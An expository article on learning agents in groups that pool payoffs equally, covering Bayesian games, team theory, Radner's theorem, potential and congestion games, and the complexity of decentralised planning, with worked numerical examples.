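# Learning agents in groups that share payoffs equally

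## The setting: groups, pooled payoffs and private types

Two rival delivery firms send drivers across the same road network. At the end of each day, each firm adds up what its drivers earned, after fuel and delays, and splits the total equally among them. A driver choosing a route therefore cares about her colleagues' earnings as much as her own, and not at all about the earnings of the other firm's drivers, although drivers from both firms slow one another down. She also knows things that other drivers may not, such as where her parcels have to go. Over many days, she can learn which routes are profitable.

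Game theorists and computer scientists study this arrangement in a general form. A population of agents, which may be people or programs, divides into non-overlapping groups. Each member receives the average of their group's payoffs, and the agents adjust their behaviour from experience. Researchers want to know whether the agents' behaviour eventually settles, and whether the agents do well once it has. Both answers depend on the size of the groups and on what each agent knows. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-group Bayesian Games*, give a routing example small enough to keep in mind throughout. Three drivers leave the same origin for either of two destinations, with two routes to each. Drivers 1 and 2 form a group, and driver 3 is on her own.

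### Games, types and beliefs

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, a list of actions for each player, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for each combination of actions. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), the standard textbook on learning in such settings, builds on this definition. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing actions, and it may include chance, as when someone playing Rock-Paper-Scissors picks each move with probability one third. A best response is a strategy that earns a player as much as possible given the others' strategies. A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if each one is a best response to the rest, so that no player gains by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, provided strategies may include chance.

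A game can have more than one equilibrium, and an equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another outcome would. Albrecht and colleagues describe a coordination game that pays two players 10 each if they pick the same option, A or B, and nothing otherwise. It has three equilibria: both pick A, both pick B, or both toss a coin, which earns them only 5 each on average. The usual example of a bad equilibrium is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version in *Potential Games* (Yildiz, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, two players earn 5 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 6 and the cooperator earns 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. A social dilemma is a situation like this one, in which each agent gains by not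 cooperating yet all do better if all cooperate.

Private information enters through types. A player's type is information that determines its payoffs and that other players may lack. In the routing example it is the driver's destination; in an auction it is what the item is worth to the bidder. Types come from a probability distribution that every player knows, the common prior. A player who learns its own type can then work out a belief, meaning the probability of the others' types given its own:

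p(others' types | own type) = p(others' types and own type) / p(own type)

Suppose two drivers both head north on 40 per cent of mornings, both head south on another 40 per cent, and go in different directions on the remaining 20 per cent, with each driver going north on half of those. A driver heading north then assigns a probability of 0.4 / 0.5, or 80 per cent, to the other going north too. A strategy in such a game is a rule with an action for each type, such as "ring road if north, city centre if south". The rules form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if, for every type, each player's rule gives the best action given the player's belief and the others' rules.

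### Pooling the payoffs

Write c₁, c₂, …, cₘ for the payoffs that the m members of a group earn individually. The pooled payoff is

C = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ) / m

and every member receives C in place of its own payoff. Yuan and colleagues define a group's payoff this way, and Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, use the same average as the reward of each learning agent on a team.

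Pooling makes a member value a colleague's gain as much as her own and ignore an outsider's gain. Suppose driver 1 would earn 9 today and her colleague, driver 2, would earn 5, so each takes home 7. Driver 1 can make a detour that costs her 2 and clears the road for driver 2, who then earns 10. If she kept her own earnings, she would refuse. With pooling, the firm's total rises from 14 to 17 and she takes home 8.50. If the detour instead helped driver 3, who is outside the firm, the firm's total would fall to 12 and she would lose 1.

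More generally, in a group of m members, an action that lowers the actor's own payoff by x and raises its groupmates' payoffs by y in total changes the pooled payoff by (y − x)/m. Dividing by m doesn't change the sign, so a member who knows all the payoffs will choose the same way whether members receive the average or the sum. But under averaging, the amount at stake for each member shrinks as m grows, which matters when agents have to learn from noisy experience.

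When the two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma are in one group, mutual cooperation still gives each of them 5, one-sided defection gives each 3, and mutual defection gives each 1. Cooperating earns 2 more whatever the other player does, so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. Radke and colleagues show this for a family of such games, in which cooperation has a cost c and a benefit b larger than c. If only one of two groupmates cooperates, each receives (b − c)/2, halfway between the b − c of mutual cooperation and the zero of mutual defection.

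At one extreme, a single group contains everybody, so all players receive the same payoff and the game is a team game, or common-reward game. At the other, every group has one member and each agent pursues its own payoff, as in ordinary game theory. Radke and colleagues label the structures by number and size of groups, so the labels for a population of 30 range from 1/30 to 30/1, with 5/6 meaning five groups of six. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) divides the field into a team-based branch, where agents share one reward, and a mixed-motive branch, where their interests partly conflict. A population of pooled groups belongs to both, because agents have common interests within each group and mixed motives between groups.

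### Who chooses, and who knows what

The payment rule does not specify who chooses the actions. Under joint choice, a group picks all its members' actions together, as a dispatcher would. Under separate choice, each member picks its own action and receives the pooled payoff. Members choosing separately may end up with a worse outcome than a dispatcher would choose, even though their payoffs are identical. For example, if the coordination game is changed so that two As yield 10 and two Bs yield 4, two groupmates who both play B are stuck, because either one who switches alone reduces both their payoffs to zero. A dispatcher would switch both to A. Team theorists call the outcome where both play B a person-by-person optimum, meaning that no single member can improve it, though several changing together might.

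A team-Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which each group as a whole plays its best joint response to the other groups. When groupmates know each other's types, every team-Nash equilibrium remains an equilibrium if members choose separately, because the dispatcher could also make any change that one member could make alone. An equilibrium under separate choice need not be a team-Nash equilibrium, as the example of the two players stuck at B shows.

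Groups differ in what their members know about one another. In the routing example, drivers 1 and 2 know each other's destinations. The generators of a large power grid all serve one goal, but each control centre receives only its local measurements. Mahajan and Yüksel use the grid as their opening example of a team in *Team Decision Theory*, a tutorial on such problems.

Sharing types greatly increases the number of plans available to a group, even with two drivers who each have two possible destinations and two routes. If the drivers tell each other their destinations, a joint plan names a pair of routes for each of the four pairs of destinations, which gives 4⁴ = 256 plans. If each driver knows only her own destination, she has four possible rules for choosing a route, so the pair has 4 × 4 = 16 plans. Those 16 are among the 256, so sharing types cannot lower the best payoff the group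 can achieve against rivals whose behaviour stays fixed. Mahajan and Yüksel use the principle that more information never reduces what a team can achieve. Rivals who react to the better-informed group can remove the advantage.

| | Groupmates know each other's types | Each member knows only its own type |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint choice** | The group acts like one player who sees all its members' types. The pooling groups of Yuan and colleagues belong here. | The group agrees on one rule per member in advance, and each member applies its rule to its own type. This is the central problem of team theory. |
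| **Separate choice** | Each member picks its own action to raise the pooled payoff, with its groupmates' types in view. | Each member settles on its own rule and has to guess at its groupmates' types as well as its rivals'. |

Games without private types fit in the left column, since the agents have nothing to hide. These include the games played by Radke and colleagues' learners, which observe the same kind of state, choose separately, and each receive the group's average payoff.

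The field's vocabulary doesn't make these distinctions clear. Yuan and colleagues call groups "cooperative" if their members choose together and share payoffs equally, and "noncooperative" if their members choose alone and keep their own payoffs. The two terms therefore differ in both who decides and how payoffs are divided. Neither term covers agents who choose alone but share payoffs equally, as the agents in most of the simulations do.

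### How the agents learn

In reinforcement learning an agent improves by trial and error. It observes the state of its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Its aim is a large sum of future rewards, usually with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Q-learning, one of the most widely used methods, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will eventually follow from action a in state s. After each step it corrects the estimate:

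Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The bracket measures how much better or worse the outcome was than the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves that estimate. Amato (2024) explains in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, for a single agent that sees the full state, the estimates converge if the agent keeps exploring and lowers the learning rate suitably. Policy gradient methods, the other main family, adjust the strategy itself in the direction that raises expected reward.

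An independent learner runs a method of this kind on its own experience and treats all other agents as part of its surroundings. Because the other agents are learning too, those surroundings keep changing, and the single-agent proof no longer applies. Albrecht and colleagues note that the known convergence results cover only restricted kinds of game, some with no more than two agents and two actions each. Amato's September 2026 revision still treats the conditions under which independent Q-learners converge as an open question. Agents with good estimates can also fail to coordinate. In the first coordination game, A and B look equally good in each player's own table, so the pair can keep mismatching.

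Independent learning still often works. Albrecht and colleagues ran it on an 11-by-11 grid where two agents had to collect two items, one of which took both agents to lift. The independent Q-learners solved the task sooner than a central learner did, and both methods eventually learned the best joint behaviour.

The central learner in that comparison was one program choosing for both agents. It had 36 pairs of actions to try in each state, while each independent learner had 6 actions. With a third agent, the central learner would have had 216 combinations. A central learner also needs a single number to maximise. For one group, that number is the pooled payoff, but rival groups have no such number in common. The common compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks among the most important principles of cooperative multi-agent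 learning. During training, a central component uses information about all the agents. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations, perhaps with limited communication. In the terms of the table above, this comes close to joint choice with private types, because the agents' rules are shaped together in training and then applied separately.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent's action caused a change in a shared reward. Du and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which one teammate does something useful while another does something unhelpful, and neither can tell from their shared reward which action helped. The problem gets harder in larger groups. In a group of 30, an action that raises the actor's own payoff by 3 and affects nobody else raises the pooled payoff each member receives by 0.1, while the 29 other members are also trying things out. One partial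 remedy, hysteretic Q-learning, uses a larger learning rate for better-than-expected results than for worse-than-expected ones, because a groupmate's experiment may have caused the bad result. Du and colleagues point out that individual rewards are easier to learn from but bring the social dilemmas back. Choosing the size of pooled groups therefore involves a tradeoff between easier credit assignment and weaker social dilemmas.

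### Potential games

In some games, improvement has to end. A potential function assigns one number to every outcome in such a way that, whenever a single player changes its action, the number changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. A game with such a function is a potential game. Yildiz shows that the Prisoner's Dilemma is one:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
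| **First player cooperates** | payoffs 5, 5; potential 0 | payoffs 0, 6; potential 1 |
| **First player defects** | payoffs 6, 0; potential 1 | payoffs 1, 1; potential 2 |

A player who switches from cooperating to defecting raises their payoff by 1, either from 5 to 6 or from 0 to 1, and the potential rises by 1 in both cases.

If players take turns and each switches only when it gains, every switch raises the potential, so play never returns to an earlier outcome. A finite game has finitely many outcomes, here four, so the switching must stop. It can stop only where no player gains by changing alone, which is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Rock-Paper-Scissors has no such equilibrium, so it has no potential, and players who keep switching to the winning move cycle forever.

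The argument shows only that players eventually stop changing their actions, and they may stop at a poor outcome. In the table, the potential is highest at mutual defection, where the two players earn the least in total. The argument also assumes that players move one at a time. If two players in the coordination game start at A and B and switch simultaneously, they land on B and A, and they can keep failing to coordinate indefinitely.

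A team game is always a potential game, because the common payoff serves as the potential. If everyone is in a single group and agents choose separately, improving their choices one at a time, those choices must therefore settle, though possibly at a person-by-person optimum far below the best outcome. When the population is split into several groups, there is no single payoff that everyone shares, so this proof no longer applies.

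A small change in payoffs can leave a game without an exact potential. In a game that has one, the mover's gains sum to zero around any loop of outcomes in which one player changes action at each step. If the second player's payoff for mutual defection in the table above rises from 1 to 2, the gains around the four outcomes are +1, +2, −1 and −1, which sum to +1, so the modified game has no exact potential. Improving moves still come to an end, because each player still gains by defecting. The game has what Yildiz calls an ordinal potential, a number that always moves in the same direction as the mover's payoff but not necessarily by the same amount.

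When types are private, even a single group needs a common prior to guarantee that the game in which players choose rules has a potential. If a game with types has a potential and all players hold the same prior, the expected value of that potential is a potential for the game in which players choose rules. Yildiz gives a counterexample for players whose priors differ. Two players always receive identical payoffs. In one state of the world they earn 1 by matching each other's action, and in the other they earn 1 by choosing different actions. The first player is certain of the matching state, and the second is certain of the other. The first keeps trying to match while the second keeps trying to differ, so they cycle without end.

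### Origins and purpose

The setting goes back to team theory, which studies members of one organisation who share a goal but hold different information. The economist Jacob Marschak began the theory in the 1950s, Roy Radner developed it in a 1962 paper, and the two published a book on it in 1972. Research on routing added coalitions that pool their costs while competing for the same roads. Radke and colleagues brought groups into reinforcement learning with organisational psychology in mind, a field that has long studied "teams of teams" among people. Yuan and colleagues then combined groups fixed in advance with private types, and knew of no earlier work that had done so.

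Researchers in cooperative AI now study much of this. Du and colleagues say the field aims to understand how agents can coordinate when their goals agree, and how they can cooperate when working together would benefit them but conflict is possible. Allan Dafoe and colleagues set out an agenda in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) and in a *Nature* article the next year, and recent work on groups of AI agents, such as *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), cites both. There is a practical need for this research, since *CooperBench* (January 2026) found that coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent given the same total workload. Researchers are interested in pooled groups partly because developers can set them directly, by deciding whose results count towards each agent's reward.

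There are four kinds of evidence. Proofs cover every game that meets their conditions, but those conditions, such as full knowledge of the payoffs or changes made one at a time, are often too strict for a real system to satisfy. Numerical studies measure how far each of many games is from a potential game, which indicates how common that helpful structure is within the family sampled. Simulations show how one learning algorithm behaved in one environment. They can reveal behaviour that equilibrium analysis misses, though a different algorithm might have behaved otherwise. Experiments that train language model agents on a shared reward are closest to the systems people use, but they also make it hardest to separate the effect of pooling from the rest of the training.

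## Proofs about a single group whose members hold private information

The oldest proofs concern a single group with no rivals. Ui (2008), in *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, starts from three ways in which members of an organisation usually differ: they control different actions, act on different information, and have different goals. Marschak and Radner's team theory drops the difference in goals, so the members share one payoff but each knows only their own type.

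In a team problem, the state of the world determines each member's type and, together with the members' actions, the pooled payoff. The group agrees in advance on a plan, made up of one rule per member. The value of a plan is its average payoff over all combinations of types:

V(plan) = Σ p(types) × payoff(types, actions the plan assigns to those types)

The best plan is the one with the highest V.

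### What private types cost

Private types do not always lower the group's payoff. In an example from Mahajan and Yüksel, the world has three states. The first member can tell only whether state 1 has occurred, and the second only whether state 3 has. The group does best if the first member plays Up in state 1 and Down otherwise, while the second plays Left in state 3 and Right otherwise. Each member sees what its choice depends on, so the group gets the best possible result in every state, and sharing types would not improve it.

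Private information lowers the group's payoff when a member's right action depends on what a colleague knows. Suppose two members are each able to do a job with probability one half, independently. The group earns 1 only if exactly one member acts and that member is able. Each member has four rules (always act, never act, act if able, act if unable), so the group has 16 plans. If both act when able, the group earns 1 when exactly one of them is able, which happens half the time. If one always acts and the other never does, the group also earns 1/2 on average. None of the 16 plans does better, and neither does choosing among them at random, since that only averages their values.

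If the members share their types, they fail only when neither is able, and the value rises to 3/4. One short message is enough. The first member announces whether it is able and acts if it is; otherwise the second member acts.

Both members want the same thing here, so selfishness cannot explain the missing quarter. In *Price of Stability in Games of Incomplete Information*, Syrgkanis (2015) calls such a loss an information gap. He measures it by comparing the best result players can achieve when each sees only their own type with the result of a coordinator who sees every type.

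### Plans that no member can improve alone

A group can also do worse than its best available plan. Suppose two members earn 2 if both play A, 1 if both play B, and 0 otherwise. Then (B,B) is a person-by-person optimum, because a member who switches alone reduces the payoff to 0, but its payoff is half that of (A,A).

Shifting gradually from B to A together lowers the group's expected payoff at first. If each member plays A with probability p, the expected payoff is 2p² + (1 − p)², which falls from 1 at p = 0 to 2/3 at p = 1/3 and returns to 1 only at p = 2/3. A group that starts at (B,B) and accepts only improvements will therefore never reach (A,A) this way.

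The outcome therefore depends on the starting point and the penalty for a mismatch. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) uses a game that pays each member 2 if both play the inferior action, 6 if both play the better one, and −10 if their actions differ. If each member starts by playing the inferior action with probability 0.9, and they take turns choosing best responses, they end up with 2 each. If the starting probability is 0.1, they end up with 6 each. A member prefers the inferior action whenever it expects the other to play it with probability above 4/7. If a mismatch paid 0 instead of −10, that threshold would be 3/4, so the heavy penalty means that more starting points lead to the poor outcome.

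Radner's theorem gives conditions under which a team problem has no such traps. He published it in 1962, in a paper that began as the discussion paper *Team Decision Problems* by Radner and Marschak (1955). The theorem applies when actions are quantities, such as hours worked or prices charged, and the payoff in every state is a concave and differentiable function of those quantities. A function is concave if a weighted average of two combinations of actions always pays at least the same weighted average of their payoffs, so it has no valleys. A differentiable function has no kinks. Under these conditions, plus a technical one about expected values, every person-by-person optimum is a best plan.

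Mahajan and Yüksel sketch the proof in terms of costs. It compares a person-by-person optimum with any other plan by following the straight line from the first plan to the second, along which all the members' rules change at once. Because the payoff has no kinks, its initial slope along this line is the sum of the slopes from changing each member's rule alone. None of those slopes can be positive, because then that member could have improved the plan by changing only its own rule. So the payoff doesn't rise at the start of the line, and because it is concave, it can't rise later.

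Both conditions are necessary. The A/B game fails the first because it has a valley. To see why kinks matter, suppose two members choose efforts between 0 and 1 and the group earns the smaller of the two, as when the slower worker sets the pace. This payoff is concave but has a kink where the efforts are equal. If both members choose 0, neither can raise the payoff alone, but together they could raise it to 1.

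Radner's technical condition requires expected payoffs to stay finite when members change their rules slightly. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) describes this condition as restrictive enough to rule out some applications. In 1982, Krainak, Speyer and Marcus replaced it with a weaker condition that is sometimes easier to check.

### Games that share their equilibria with a team

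Ui extends these results to players with different goals, building on a definition from *Axiomatic characterizations of solutions for Bayesian games* (van Heumen, Peleg and colleagues, 1996). A game with types is a Bayesian potential game if its payoffs have a potential in every state of the world. A player doesn't know the state, but whatever it believes, its expected gain from changing its action equals the expected change in the potential. Each type's best response is therefore the same as if its payoff were the potential, so the game has the same Bayesian Nash equilibria as a team whose members all receive the potential.

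Ui can then apply Radner's theorem to that imaginary team. Suppose the potential is concave and differentiable in every state, its expected value has an upper bound, and the technical condition holds. Then any rules that satisfy the first-order conditions maximise the expected potential. Rules satisfy these conditions if, for every type, a tiny change in a player's action leaves that player's expected payoff unchanged.

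Concavity also helps guarantee that an equilibrium exists. With infinitely many types, a game may have no Bayesian Nash equilibrium even if each player has only a few actions. Einy and Haimanko (2019) prove in *Equilibrium Existence in Games With a Concave Bayesian Potential* that a continuous, concave potential guarantees a Bayesian Nash equilibrium when each player's set of actions is closed, bounded and convex. The equilibrium needs no randomisation, and the result holds however information is distributed among the players.

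A stronger conclusion follows if the potential is quadratic and concave, with fixed coefficients on the squares and products of actions, and if the signals and the unknown quantities have a joint normal distribution. The game then has exactly one equilibrium, in which each player's action is a linear function of its signal. Take two members with the common payoff

−a₁² − a₂² + 2ρa₁a₂ + 2θ(a₁ + a₂)

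where θ is unknown, with mean 0 and variance 1. Each member sees θ plus an error that also has variance 1. If ρ is positive, a larger action by one member makes a larger action by the other more worthwhile; if ρ is negative, it makes it less worthwhile.

Let ρ be 1/2 and let the errors be independent. A member's best estimate of θ is half its own signal, and so is its best estimate of its colleague's signal. If both multiply their signals by b, the first-order condition becomes b = 1/2 + (1/2)(1/2)b, which gives b = 2/3. Ui's general formula gives the group's expected payoff in this case and several others:

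| | Both members see the same error | Errors are independent | Errors are independent and members exchange signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ρ = 1/2** | 2.00 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| **ρ = −1/2** | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Exchanging signals helps in both rows, because more information always helps a team. Without an exchange, members do better with the same error if their actions reinforce each other, since they then move together, and with independent errors if their actions substitute for each other. Jacques Crémer proved this for teams in 1990, and Ui extended the comparison to a wider class of games, where it sometimes reverses.

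Better information can leave people worse off when they are not a team. Suppose each of two people chooses an action a, which adds 2θa − a² to their own payoff and reduces the other's by 2a². If both know θ, each chooses a = θ, gains θ² from it and loses 2θ² to the other's action, for a net loss of θ². If neither knows anything about θ, both choose 0 and lose nothing. If they pooled their payoffs, each would count the full effect of their action, 2θa − 3a², and choose θ/3. Each would then gain θ²/3, so knowing θ would help them.

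### Pooling revenue and pooling payoffs

In that example, the players' separate payoffs have a concave potential and their equilibrium maximises it, but the potential omits the harm they do each other. Ui's theorem therefore guarantees a good outcome only to the extent that the potential measures what the group cares about.

Ui gives a simple model of a firm in which this matters. The n members produce a total value v and split it equally, but each pays the cost of its own effort. Member i receives

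v(a)/n − cᵢ(aᵢ)

and the potential is v(a)/n − Σ cᵢ(aᵢ). It counts every member's cost in full but only one nth of the value.

Suppose two members produce a value of 4(a₁ + a₂), at private costs of a₁² and a₂². If they share only the value, each receives 2 for every unit of its own effort and chooses an effort of 1. Total welfare is 8 − 2 = 6. If they share the costs too, each maximises half of 4(a₁ + a₂) − a₁² − a₂² and chooses an effort of 2, which raises welfare to 16 − 8 = 8. In the delivery firm, drivers under the first arrangement split the takings but buy their own fuel, while under the second they split what is left after fuel.

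The gap widens quickly with size. If every unit of effort still produces 4, the results are:

| Members | Effort each, sharing value only | Total welfare | Effort each, sharing value and costs | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 7.6 | 2 | 40 |

Under value sharing, total welfare never reaches 8 however many members join. The designer of a shared reward has to decide whether it includes individual agents' costs, and this choice can matter more than how many agents share the reward.

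Syrgkanis bounds the loss that arises when the potential differs from welfare, in games where players minimise costs and their types determine which actions are available to them. The plan with the lowest expected potential is an equilibrium. If the potential always lies between λ and μ times the total cost, this plan costs at most μ/λ times as much as the best plan with private types. Multiplying μ/λ by the information gap bounds the plan's cost relative to that of the all-seeing coordinator. In his main application, network users split the cost of each link equally among those who use it. In this game, μ/λ grows with the logarithm of the number of users, while the information gap stays below a constant in several versions.

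When a group pools its whole payoff, the potential is total welfare divided by the number of members. The best plan is then always an equilibrium, though the group still has to find it. Any shortfall between that plan and what a coordinator could achieve comes only from the information gap.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

For a one-shot problem with finitely many types and actions, a computer could in principle check every plan, but the number of plans grows too fast for this to be practical. A group of five members, each with four types and three actions, has 3²⁰ possible plans, or about 3.5 billion.

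Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, proved that finding the best plan is NP-hard, even for two members with two actions each and costs of only 0 or 1. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems, including the travelling salesman problem, that nobody knows how to solve in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The problem is easy for someone who sees every member's type, because they can look up the best actions in a table.

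Tsitsiklis and Athans explain that it is relatively easy to find a person-by-person optimum, which is a plan that no member can improve by changing only their own part, but that no simple test shows whether it is also the best plan. Radner's theorem supplies such a test for concave problems, but it does not apply when members choose from a list of separate actions, because those problems are not concave.

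Special structure can make the search manageable. In one of their problems, two sensors each send a single bit to a centre that must decide between two hypotheses. If the sensors' errors are independent under each hypothesis, each sensor can choose its bit by checking whether its reading favours one hypothesis strongly enough to pass a threshold. With 20 possible readings per sensor, that leaves 21 × 21 = 441 pairs of rules to compare. Without independence, there can be 2⁴⁰ pairs, about a trillion.

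*Exploiting Structure in Cooperative Bayesian Games* (Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan, 2012) uses two kinds of structure to find good plans. In every such game, the value of a plan is a sum with one term per combination of types, and each term depends only on the actions the plan assigns to those types. In some games, the payoff is also a sum of parts that each involve only a few agents. Pooled payoffs often have this form, because they average individual earnings and a driver's earnings may depend on only a few colleagues. The paper's algorithm, which passes messages between the terms of the sum, found near-optimal plans for larger problems than earlier methods could handle.

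### Groups that act over time

Most learning agents act repeatedly, so one member's action may change what another member later sees, and actions can carry messages. Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968 how much this complicates even a tiny problem. A first controller sees a number exactly and can shift it, at a cost. A second controller sees the shifted number with some noise and tries to cancel it. All the random quantities are normally distributed, the system is linear and the costs are quadratic, yet the best rules are not linear. The first controller gains from shifting the number to values that the second can easily tell apart. *Intractable Problems in Control Theory* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1986) proved that a version with finitely many values is NP-complete, which helps explain why attempts to solve it by computer had failed.

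The standard model of a group acting over time is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every member receives its own observation and chooses an action. The actions change the state, and the group receives one common reward. A member's rule for choosing actions may depend on everything it has seen so far, so the number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of steps. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, counts about two million rules for a single agent with two actions and two observations over three steps, and more than 10¹⁰² over five.

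Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that finding the best plan for a fixed number of steps is NEXP-hard, even with two agents. This means it is at least as hard as any problem whose solution, once guessed, can be checked in exponential time. Unlike NP-hardness, this rules out a polynomial-time method without relying on an unproved conjecture. A single controller that sees the state can find its best plan in polynomial time. If it sees the state only partially, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

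Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to determine whether tiles can cover an enormous grid so that all neighbouring tiles match. In the task, each agent receives one random location, which the other doesn't see, and must name a tile for it. If the two locations are equal or adjacent, the tiles are checked for conflicts. The agents avoid an expected loss only if they have agreed on a valid tiling of the whole grid in advance, so finding a good plan means solving the puzzle.

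Finding even an approximately optimal plan is hard, as Sinha and colleagues note, so they aim for a person-by-person optimum instead. Their method gives each agent a limited memory and improves one agent's rule at a time, with an adjusted objective that helps it avoid poor optima. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the model, and it came close to the best known results on several standard test problems.

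Problems get easier when members interfere less with one another. According to Garrido-Merchán, the difficulty drops to NP-complete if each member fully observes its own part of the world and affects the others only through the common reward. If members can share all their observations without penalty, their problem becomes that of a single controller. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) studies agents that learn what to tell each other when communication carries a penalty. It gives methods that run only slightly slower than polynomial time for several cases in which, whenever one agent's action affects what another observes, the second agent also knows what the first knew. These methods require further conditions, without which the problem can become intractable.

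### Where learning agents depart from the proofs

The limits in these proofs also apply to learning agents. For example, no learning method can raise the average of the two members in the able-or-unable problem above 1/2 unless they can pass on information about their types. The proofs' guarantees of good outcomes carry over less well to learning agents.

Team theory assumes that members know the payoff function and the probabilities of the types, and that they agree on a plan before the types appear. An independent learner starts with none of this. Garrido-Merchán warns that a method valid for planning may be useless for learning. For example, some exact methods for Dec-POMDPs require the state transition probabilities, which a learner would first have to estimate.

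Concavity usually fails as well. Many choices are discrete, such as a driver's choice between routes or a simulated agent's choice from a short list of moves. Randomising doesn't restore concavity, because the expected payoff then depends on products of the members' probabilities, which created the valley between (B,B) and (A,A). Even when actions are quantities, an agent built on a neural network learns by adjusting the network's weights, and a payoff that is concave in the actions is generally not concave in the weights.

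Finally, learners tend to change at the same time, and even a perfectly concave problem can then go wrong. Suppose three members share the payoff

−(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²) − 1.6(a₁a₂ + a₁a₃ + a₂a₃) + 2(a₁ + a₂ + a₃)

In the best plan, each member chooses about 0.38. If all three start at 0 and repeatedly choose their best responses at the same time, they move to 1, then to −0.6, then to 1.96, with ever larger swings. The first move cuts their common payoff from 0 to −1.8. If they took turns instead, they would converge on the best plan.

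## Proofs about when pooling within groups removes a stable outcome

The members of a single group always reach a stable outcome if they take turns improving their pooled payoff. With several groups, taking turns may not be enough, even if everyone knows all the payoffs and nobody has a private type. Some games have a stable outcome both when players keep their own payoffs and when they all share one payoff, but not when the same players form two groups. The clearest examples come from traffic.

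### Congestion games

In a congestion game, players choose among shared resources, such as roads, and the cost of a resource to each user depends only on how many players use it. A driver's total cost is the sum of the costs of the roads on their route. Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every such game has a pure equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

Write ℓᵣ(j) for what each user of road r pays when it has j users, and nᵣ for the number who actually use it. Rosenthal's potential, as *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) sets it out, is

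Φ = Σ over roads r of [ℓᵣ(1) + ℓᵣ(2) + … + ℓᵣ(nᵣ)]

When a driver switches roads, the sum for the road she leaves loses its last term, which equals her cost there, and the sum for the road she joins gains a term equal to her new cost. Φ therefore changes by the same amount as her cost. Every improving move lowers her cost and therefore Φ, so the moves must end.

Conversely, every game with an exact potential is equivalent to some congestion game. *A Unified Model of Congestion Games with Priorities* (2024) reviews this result. It also reviews the result that, if each player picks a single resource, improving moves reach a pure equilibrium in a number of steps at most polynomial in the game's size.

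The potential Φ differs from the total cost. If a road has a cost of 0 for a lone driver and 12 each for two drivers, then two drivers using it add 0 + 12 = 12 to Φ, but their costs total 24. Pooling makes drivers care about this total.

### Four drivers on two roads

In a coalitional congestion game, each group of drivers chooses roads for all its members so as to minimise their total cost, and therefore also their average cost. *Equilibrium and Potential in Coalitional Congestion Games* (Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky, 2011) gives an example with four drivers and two identical roads, A and B. A road costs each user 0, 12, 16 or 18 when it has one, two, three or four users.

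Suppose first that the drivers keep their own payoffs. With two on each road, everyone pays 12, and a driver who switched would pay 16. The even split is stable, and it has the lowest potential:

| Drivers on the two roads | Potential | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 24 | 48 |
| 3 and 1 | 28 | 48 |
| 4 and 0 | 46 | 72 |

Now let drivers 1, 2 and 3 form a group, with driver 4 on her own. The group never gains by putting all its members on one road, so it puts two on one road and one on the other. If driver 4 joins the road with two members, the group pays 16 + 16 + 0 = 32 and she pays 16. If she joins the road with one member, the group pays 36 and she pays 12. She therefore prefers the even split, while the group prefers that she join its two members so that the third pays nothing.

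From any of these outcomes, somebody gains by moving:

| Move | Drivers on A | Drivers on B | Group's total cost | Driver 4's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 32 | 16 |
| Driver 4 goes to B | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 36 | 12 |
| Driver 2 goes to B | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 32 | 16 |
| Driver 4 goes to A | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 36 | 12 |
| Driver 2 goes to A | 1, 2, 4 | 3 | 32 | 16 |

The last row is the same as the first, so the four moves can repeat forever. Each move lowers the mover's cost by 4, whether the mover is driver 4 or the group. The game has no pure equilibrium.

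Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky treat the group as one player, but their example also has no pure equilibrium when members choose separately and each receives the pooled payoff. Each move in the cycle changes only one driver's road. When driver 2 first goes to B, her cost and driver 3's each rise from 12 to 16, while driver 1's falls from 12 to 0. The group's average cost falls from 12 to about 10.67, so a driver who receives the pooled payoff makes this move without a dispatcher. Having all members on one road is not stable either, because any member who leaves lowers the group's total cost, from 54 to 32 or from 48 to 36.

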